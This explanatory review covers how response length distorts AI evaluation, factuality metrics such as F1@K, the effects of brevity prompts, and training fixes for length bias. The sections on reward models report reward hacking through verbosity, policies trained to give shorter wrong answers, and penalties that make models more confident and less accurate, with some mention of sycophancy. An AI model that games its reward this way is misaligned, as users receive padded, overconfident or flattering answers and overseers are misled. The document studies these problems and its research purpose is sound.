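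Much of this difficulty arises because the user doesn't specify a length. If someone asks for at most 150 words, a 300-word answer doesn't meet the request, and two answers within the limit can be compared on content without correcting for length. Benchmarks with stated word limits take this approach. The grader must also know the limit, and the rubric may need rewriting, because 150 words may not be enough to cover every point in one written for answers of any length. This approach doesn't establish how long an answer should be when the user sets no limit.

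### A procedure for comparing assistants

An evaluator who can generate new answers should start by fixing the lengths, giving every model the same questions at several limits, such as 75, 150 and 300 words. The evaluator should state the limit in each request and count the visible answer separately from any hidden reasoning. Answers that miss the limit should stay in the results as misses, because dropping them would make a model that overruns on the hard questions look better than it is.

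The next step is to compare answers within bands of actual length. In this invented example, two assistants each answer 100 questions:

| Length of answer | X: answers | X: mean score | Y: answers | Y: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 words | 20 | 6.0 | 80 | **6.4** |
| 151 to 300 words | 80 | 8.0 | 20 | **8.3** |
| All | 100 | **7.6** | 100 | 6.8 |

Y is better in both bands, and X is ahead overall only because it writes more long answers. But if the assistants chose their own lengths, each band may contain different questions for X and Y. X may have given short answers only to questions where there was little to gain. Comparing the two on the same question at the same stated length limit avoids this problem.

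Bands with few answers can distort the score. Dubois and colleagues tested a metric that gives equal weight to the win rates in two bands: answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter. The truncation trick raised this metric by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points for their regression-based metric, because a handful of good answers could make up a whole band. Requiring a minimum number of answers per band is a sensible precaution.

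Sometimes two models' responses barely overlap in length. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. At matched length, models trained on its curated data were correct 17.55 percentage points more often than the same models trained on the uncurated data. But its 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per response, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284. Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, so the company could not compare them at matched length. A regression could still estimate the accuracy gap at equal length, but only by extrapolating. It is better to report each model's length alongside its accuracy.

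Plotting mean score against mean length at each limit, with error bars, gives one curve per model. If one curve is higher throughout, that model is better at every length tested, and nobody needs to agree on a length penalty. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much the reader minds length, and the crossing point is more useful than a single ranking. Reports that must give a single number should also include the raw score and mean length, as OpenAI's tables do, so that others can apply a different penalty.

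The last check needs human readers who know the task. Someone who cannot tell whether a tax rule or a drug dose is right may judge an answer by how thorough it looks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page advertises a leaderboard on which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers and "read every word". These readers should not know which model wrote each answer, and it helps to ask them separately whether anything necessary is missing, whether anything is superfluous, and which answer they would rather have received. Their time is expensive, so a team might give them a sample from each band and use an AI judge for the rest. If the judge agrees with them less often when one answer is much longer than the other, length bias is the first explanation to suspect.

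## How answer length affects facts and readers

A longer answer can contain more correct facts, but it usually contains more false ones too. Whether the longer answer is better depends on how many facts the reader wants and how much harm a false one does. The usual metric, F1@K, has a parameter K for the number of facts wanted, but its assumption about the harm of a false fact is implicit.

### Counting supported facts

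*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced F1@K, the prompt set LongFact and the automatic fact-checker SAFE. LongFact has 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into single claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and discard any irrelevant to the prompt. It then searches Google for each remaining claim and checks whether the results support it.

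Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported facts the reader wants. Then:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

P is factual precision, the share of the answer's claims that are supported. Recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, so supported claims beyond K don't raise it. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. It is zero if the answer has no supported claims.

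Suppose a short answer contains 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long answer contains 40, 30 of them supported. Their precision is 0.90 and 0.75, respectively.

| K | Short answer (9 of 10) | Long answer (30 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | **0.95** | 0.86 |
| 10 | **0.90** | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.60 | **0.86** |
| 30 | 0.45 | **0.86** |

At K = 10, the short answer has a recall of 0.9 and scores slightly higher than the long one. At K = 30, its recall is 0.3, and the long answer scores almost twice as much. The two tie at K = 11, so on this measure the long answer is better for a reader who wants a dozen facts, even though a quarter of its claims are unsupported.

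That tolerance for error comes from the formula. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, and S is no more than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 30 the short answer scores 0.45, so even a claim with a 25% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. Training an assistant to maximise F1@K with a large K would therefore encourage guessing.

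Some readers may mind errors much more than others. The long answer has 21 more supported claims than the short one, but also 9 more unsupported ones. Anyone who minds an unsupported claim more than about 2.3 times as much as they value a supported one is better off with the short answer, even if they would have liked 30 facts. That probably includes someone checking whether two medicines interact, but not someone gathering leads for an article who will verify everything anyway.

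Precision alone has the opposite fault, because an assistant can raise it by saying very little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applied five training methods to the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced one-sentence answers that averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original model. That method also had the lowest F1@K.

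### Deciding how many facts an answer needs

Researchers rarely know K, the number of facts a reader wants. *VERISCORE* (2024), a widely used scoring method, sets K to the median number of facts in the answers under test, so the length that models happen to produce becomes the standard for how much they should say. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models moved K enough to shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. K is certain only when the task supplies the facts. In one setting of *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), for example, a model must use every claim on a given list, so K is the length of the list.

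It is also odd that a fact's value drops to zero at K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a smoother rule in its training reward, which combines precision, the logarithm of one plus the number of supported claims, and a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's. Before weighting, the logarithmic term rises by 0.095 for the tenth supported claim and 0.033 for the thirtieth, so each supported claim adds something, but less than the one before.

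Neither rule accounts for whether a fact is useful. Under both, "Paris is the capital of France" would earn credit in a biography of a French footballer. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a version of the logarithmic reward, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Every method that produced long answers included such filler in about two fifths of them. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general factual requests. Those figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims removed by the relevance filter were in fact irrelevant, judging by the cases where two human annotators agreed.

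Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail requested, so it can't be derived by counting the facts in models' answers. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of facts, and has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, or how central it is to the topic. Recall then gives more credit for the more important facts. If three facts have weights of 1, 1 and 0.25, an answer with the first two has a weighted recall of 89%, compared with 67% if all three counted equally.

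Jafari and colleagues also compared the number of claims each model made with the share of listed facts it covered. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. With all facts weighted equally, Gemini covered 44.4% of the list and GPT-4o mini covered 42.6%, but Gemini's precision was 28.6%, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o mini. The models differ in more than length, but the comparison shows that a model can make many more claims while covering few additional facts on the list. The researchers also found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

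### Why precision falls as answers lengthen

Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model fixed and changed only the number of words requested. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Their checker searches for each claim on Wikipedia, then on Google if that fails. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 786 claims, compared with 84.5% for SAFE.

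Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These are averages over whole answers, so they understate the problem in the added text. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the last 400 words of a 500-word biography have a precision of about 89.5%. That is an error rate of 10.5%, nearly double the 5.5% of the 100-word version. Most of the drop also comes early, since by the same arithmetic the second hundred words are already at about 90% and the following three hundred are hardly worse. (The calculation is rough, because the model writes each biography afresh and does not simply extend the shorter one.)

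Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One is that early errors lead to later ones. In the biographies they studied, a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but they found no significant link between claims further apart. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model write the rest. The opening sentence's precision fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography scored 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after an unaltered opening.

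The amount of preceding text, another possible explanation, appeared to have little effect on precision. The model wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words about the person's career. The career section's precision stayed close to 92.5% however long the earlier section was.

The remaining possibility was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out. An experiment tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split evenly between two topics, using the same topics in both conditions. Splitting the answer raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points for every pair of topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Since the answers were equally long, the difference suggests that precision falls when the model has to write more about a single topic.

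This evidence is indirect, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't inspect what the model knew. It also comes from a single model that is now old. If the explanation is right, the safe length of an answer would depend on the subject. A model could safely write much more about a head of state than about a minor actor, so a fixed word limit would be too strict for the first and too loose for the second. Giving the model documents to draw on should increase the safe length.

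Precision scores from these studies are not directly comparable because the models and the evidence used to check them differ. GPT-4o's biographies score above 90% with one checker, while the untrained Llama model's score about 35% in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, and all six models score below 15% on biographies in Jafari and colleagues. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, checking claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points. An unsupported claim is also not always false. Where Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

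### When a request for brevity helps or hurts

Two well-known tests seem to give conflicting results on whether asking a model for brevity makes it more accurate. Brevity should help if a model's first hundred words are its most reliable.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing company Giskard, found that requests for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The study used 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based mostly on satirical articles. Some prompts were neutral, and others asked for an answer that was concise, brief, short or "in a few words". One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between Macron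 and Meloni.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that a good rebuttal needs room to reject the premise, explain the error and give the right information. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because the judges also accepted a reply that the model was unaware of any such event, which takes fewer than ten words. Six models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max, also showed no significant loss. The request for a short answer may cause errors partly by implying that a short answer exists, so that the model supplies a name instead of questioning the premise.

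Hakim found that telling large models to be brief raised their accuracy on 115 selected problems from 40.2% to 66.5%. The same instruction lowered small models' accuracy by about three points. The brief prompts allowed 50 words for a mathematics problem, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for a multiple-choice question. When the prompts allowed no explanation, large models scored 61.7%, which was lower than with the brief prompts.

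The selection of problems inflates the gain, and the answer format may also have contributed. The brief multiple-choice prompt asked for the letter of the answer, while the ordinary one just ended with "Answer:". The grading program marked a response wrong if it found no letter, which favours the brief prompt. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but a random sample is weaker evidence about problems picked because large models failed on them. The most striking claim, that brevity put large models ahead of small ones in mathematics and science, rests on 13 problems in one subject and 11 in the other.

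Even with those discounts, the two findings are compatible, because brevity removes different things from different answers.

| Kind of question | What a shorter answer tends to lose | Measured effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The correction | 11 of 17 models resist misinformation less well |
| Problem with one right answer | Surplus working | Large models rise from 40.2% to 66.5% on selected problems |
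| Biography | Less certain details | Precision is 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500 |
| Everyday request | Items the user asked for | Answers judged to miss something rise from 12.6% to 22.9% |

The last row compares unmodified models with Alyosify and colleagues' method, which combines an instruction with an early stop. Their judge over-reports missing parts. They also tested cutting the original answers to save as many tokens as their system did. The judge scored the cut answers 6.46 out of 10 and found 11% of them complete, while the answers written to be short scored 8.04 and 77% were complete. Yet the answers written to be short kept only 37% of the original content, against 58% for the cut ones, so writing a good short answer evidently involves more than keeping the first part of a long one.

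For problems that require reasoning, the effect of a word limit also depends on where the model reasons. The models in Hakim's test reasoned in the visible answer, so the word limit restricted their reasoning too, which it need not do when the reasoning is hidden. *The Virtues of Brevity* reports that choosing the shortest of several sampled solutions to a hard problem works well. It suggests that this is because models write concisely when they are confident and ramble when they are not. If so, shortness is a symptom of a good solution, and forcing a model that is unsure to be brief would not produce one.

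Short answers are not always accurate. In the Arabic question test *HalluScore* (2026), OpenAI's o3 averaged 5.2 words and gave factually false answers more than 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet averaged 21.7 words and gave false answers 35.8% of the time. The Claude models, which wrote longer answers, were more often partly wrong, but a five-word answer has little room to mix true and false claims. The models also differ in ability, so the results don't show how o3 would have done with longer answers.

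The Phare paper tested models from early 2025 and before, but newer ones may still have the problem. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found that newer models are not always better on hallucination. All of this concerns instructions given to finished models, but a length penalty applied during training can also reduce accuracy. Before adding "be concise" to a system prompt, a team could run its own questions with and without the instruction, including some with false premises, some that need working out and some that ask for several things at once. It could also try a version that asks the model to correct any false assumption before being brief, which adds a few words only to the answers that need a correction.

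### What length does to the reader

An answer can have perfect precision and still mislead its reader about how far to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people saw a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

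Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time. If short explanations leave readers 75% sure of its answers and long ones leave them 85% sure, the extra text triples their overconfidence, from 5 percentage points to 15. This could happen even if every sentence in the long explanation is true. F1@K can't measure this harm, which is greatest for readers who don't know the subject, since they have little to go on besides how the answer looks.

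Steyvers and colleagues also found a remedy that does not depend on length. When they reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence in each answer, readers' estimates came closer to the truth and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A brevity setting should therefore keep phrases like "I'm not sure, but" when the model is uncertain, because readers need them to judge the answer. Hedging every answer equally would not help, because readers could not tell which ones were doubtful.

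Preference votes are a weak check on how answer length affects accuracy or what readers learn. Dora reports that the models people prefer on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) are not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. A voter who finds a long explanation convincing may prefer it for the same reason they overestimate its accuracy. It is still useful to know which length people prefer, since they have to use the answers, but their preference does not show whether they learned more.

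Longer answers also take more time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word answer takes 25 seconds and a 500-word answer just over two minutes. If the short answer in the F1@K example runs to 100 words and the long one to 400, the reader spends another 75 seconds to get 21 more supported claims and 9 unsupported ones, with nothing to show which are supported. Checking the claims would take far longer than reading them. Much of the extra reading may also add very little. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets and found that their responses were often substantially longer than necessary.

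A direct test of a default length would measure these effects separately. A team could give different readers a short or a long version of the same answer, time them, then remove the text and ask a few questions about it, including one that requires using the information rather than repeating it. Some of the answers should be wrong, and readers should rate how confident they are that the answer they read is right. The extra detail is worth keeping if it improves readers' scores on the questions. If it only makes them more confident, and they are as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones, the team should cut it even if readers prefer the longer version.

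## Why trained assistants run long, and how to shorten them

A team that wants shorter answers needs to know which stage of training made them long. Labellers may prefer long answers, the reward model may exaggerate that preference, or reinforcement learning may optimize for it too strongly. Experiments on early assistants pointed mainly to the reward model. Newer reward models have different faults, and some remedies for length create further problems.

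### How much of the early gains came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used three datasets whose preferences came from different sources. People made the 19,600 comparisons in WebGPT, the preferred answers in the 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs were those with more upvotes, and a model wrote the 40,000 pairs of synthetic dialogue when prompted for helpful or unhelpful replies.

On all three, the policies wrote longer answers after training and earned more reward. To see whether the answers had also improved in other ways, Singhal and colleagues sorted them into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

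| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after | Rise in reward | Rise within bands | Share within bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| Synthetic dialogue | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from answers moving into longer length bands. The 2% figure is uncertain because few bands contained answers from both before and after training. But a stronger KL penalty, which kept answer lengths before and after training closer together, raised it only to 15.1%. The Stack Exchange answers started close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

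The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content altogether. It was highest at a target length L and fell away on either side:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An AI judge compared each trained policy with the model it started from. On WebGPT, the policy rewarded only for length won 56% of the time and the ordinary policy won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on the dialogues.

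The judge's preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetition and padding are unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to gain length by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only policy wrote 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. Training therefore improved the answers, at least by this judge's ratings, but a learned model of human preferences added little beyond what rewarding token count achieved.

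### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The preference data were only mildly skewed toward longer answers, which won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of the dialogue pairs. The reward models were much more strongly skewed. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for dialogue.

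Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to the pairs that the reward models learned. On most pairs, the models' scores for the two answers stayed close throughout training. The models learned to judge confidently mostly those pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Length is easy to detect, so a model that has difficulty judging anything else about an answer will rely on it.

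Reinforcement learning then amplifies the result, as it did for the labellers who split 60 to 40. If a reward model learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, the ideal policy at a β of 0.04 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300, though real training stops well short of that.

This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call traits such as verbosity "survivor features" because they remain when a reward model compresses many criteria into a single number. It is easier for a policy to produce more of such a trait than to produce a better answer.

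### Newer reward models can err in either direction

Since those experiments, developers have tried to remove length bias from their preference data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had worked, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A good reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

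| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model has the classic bias. It cannot tell right from wrong when the solutions are about equally long, yet it picks the padded correct solution most of the time. The four newer models do the opposite. Padding a correct solution makes them more likely to prefer a wrong one, by as much as 25 percentage points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. (A small language model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced mistakes, in which case the solutions deserved some of the drop.)

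Current reward models can favour brevity on some kinds of request and length on others. Skywork-Llama-8B can penalise padding in mathematics, but its scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers chat and safety as well as reasoning, with a correlation of 0.27. When Li and colleagues used it for ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's chat answers doubled in length. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on the kinds of request the assistant will receive.

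### Changing the data

The earliest way to shorten a model's answers is to change the text it first learns from. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI used concise, correct examples to train models that answer questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model was 69.1% accurate, compared with 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, and used about 1/35 as much computation per correct answer. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The result also may not carry over to open-ended conversation, because many questions about images can be answered in a few words.

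A developer can also balance the preference pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for every size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The outcome varied widely:

- On Stack Exchange, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary policy's 257-token answers 57% of the time.
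- On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared too, but so did most of the reward model's skill. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing.
- On the dialogues, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Balancing works if the data contain something besides length for the reward model to learn. A gentler change was to add pairs in which an answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question. These pairs don't target length, but adding them halved the reward's correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, without lowering accuracy. The resulting policy wrote 139 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, so about 40% of the ordinary policy's length was unnecessary, as far as that judge could tell.

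### Separating length from the reward

ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the data unchanged and gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the first and train the policy on the second. This is cleaner than throwing away data, but if longer responses are usually more detailed, an output uncorrelated with length may score detail too low.

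Reward calibration adjusts the scores of a reward model that has already been trained. Huang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, fit a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtract it from the scores. According to the DatologyAI paper, this raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of fixed answer pairs, by 3.11 points.

A later paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), reported less encouraging results after applying the calibration to five reward models and using each to pick the best of several answers. Across the pooled AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

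An invented example shows how both can be true. One question has answers of 100 and 120 tokens, each worth 1 point. Another has answers of 500 and 520 tokens, each worth 3 points. Across all four answers, length and reward correlate almost perfectly, although length makes no difference to reward within either question. Calibration subtracts about 0.005 points per token. This reduces the overall correlation to about −0.05, but the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.1 points higher. Since training and best-of-n sampling only compare answers to the same prompt, the correction has created a bias toward shorter answers that the policy can exploit.

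The effects on quality were mixed. Length-controlled win rates fell for two of the reward models and rose for two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations over padded solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and treat the difference as a "length direction". Removing this direction from each answer's activations before scoring raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones about the same. Skywork-Llama-8B improved much less, from 67.7% to 69.8%. When the five reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the correction reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised length-controlled win rates for four of the five.

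### Adding a length term to DPO

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to repair, so the correction has to go into the loss. R-DPO, which Park and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the policy should maximise r − α|y|, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and α is the price of a token. The ideal policy is then proportional to π_ref·exp((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for r gives the usual DPO expression plus α|y|, and substituting that into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

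$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

Without the last term, this is the standard DPO loss given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The extra term attributes part of the labeller's choice to length. Suppose α is 0.005 and the two answers differ by 100 tokens. At the start of training both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO pulls the policy towards every chosen answer with a strength of 0.5. Under R-DPO the strength is 0.38 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter. A preference for the short answer therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as a preference for the long one.

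Lamparth and colleagues note that subtracting a fixed length penalty from the reward gives the same ideal policy as R-DPO, though training on a fixed set of pairs may not reach it. They also list the R-DPO paper among five studies in which a correction lowers true quality in at least one reported setting.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

In reinforcement learning, the simplest remedy is to subtract λ points from the reward per 100 tokens, as in the four-answer example. Singhal and colleagues tried such a penalty, scaled to the recent spread of rewards. On two of their three datasets, the reward did not rise during training. On the dialogues, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without it.

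Interventions that targeted length less directly did better on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and spread cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, with a win rate of 49%. No intervention worked on all three datasets, and nearly every policy still wrote more than the model it started from.

Li and colleagues explain that subtracting a length penalty can go wrong because the policy can raise its total reward by writing less, which is easier than answering better. The problem is worst with GRPO, which takes the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average and divides it by the group's spread. If the model gets a mathematics problem wrong every time, all its answers earn zero for correctness. Their rewards then differ only in the length penalty, and dividing by the spread magnifies that difference, so the policy can only learn from that problem to give shorter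 wrong answers.

### Multiplying the reward instead

GR³ avoids this by scaling the reward. For answer i in a group sampled for one prompt, with reward R_i, length ℓ_i and average group length ℓ̄, the new reward is:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

With α at 0.33, the value Li and colleagues use for mathematics, a correct answer of half the average length keeps 86% of its reward, and one of twice the average length keeps 60%. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so shortening it doesn't increase the reward.

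Because each answer is compared with its group, hard questions, which draw longer answers, have a larger allowance than easy ones. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that divides by the standard deviation of the group's lengths instead of using the mean. Answers to easy problems are similar in length, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens are penalized heavily. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mostly manageable problems, fell to between 60.5% and 76.0%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training and 88.7% for GR³. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained with the earlier method wrote one line of garbled working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

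Li and colleagues choose α so that training doesn't discourage a hypothetical answer with the group's highest original reward and exactly average length. This requires the answer's scaled reward to be at least the group's average. They use the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of cases. They exclude groups in which every answer has the top reward but the lengths differ, because the condition fails for those groups.

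For chat this procedure gives an α of only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length loses just 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. The chat reward is a logistic function of how far an answer's score exceeds that of a reference answer, so it flattens out near 1. Early in training, an answer that beats the reference by one point gets a reward of 0.73 and one that matches it gets 0.50, and the length penalty is negligible beside that gap. Once answers beat the reference by seven or eight points, another point adds less than 0.001 to the reward, and doubling the length subtracts more than that. This probably explains why answers in the GR³ chat runs first grew and then shrank again.

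The table gives the chat results. Arena-Hard-Auto scores have no correction for length, but the AlpacaEval scores do.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | **85.9** | 1,377 | **44.1** | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
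| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | **92.8** | 1,178 | **55.8** | 765 |

GR³ scored at least as well as plain GRPO in every case, with far shorter answers. On the smaller model, plain GRPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6.

### When a penalty shortens answers and damages something else

A length penalty can do harm that neither benchmark would detect. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four copies at each setting. Then they asked the models 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

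| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | **0.41** |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | **0.84** |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | **0.41** |
| Right answers stated more confidently than wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | **0.65** |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
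| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The stronger penalty cut responses by a sixth, from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the models also became much worse at trivia and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. A team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have counted the result as a success.

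Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution." When a correction removes one easy source of reward, training shifts the policy toward others that correlate with it. This is likely to reduce expressions of doubt, because they use tokens and reward models already penalize them. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made reward models less likely to rank it above a plainly stated wrong one. The rate fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 27.1 points for Skywork-Llama-8B.

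Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, but it did not measurably do so in the training experiment, where the models already abandoned most of their right answers when challenged.

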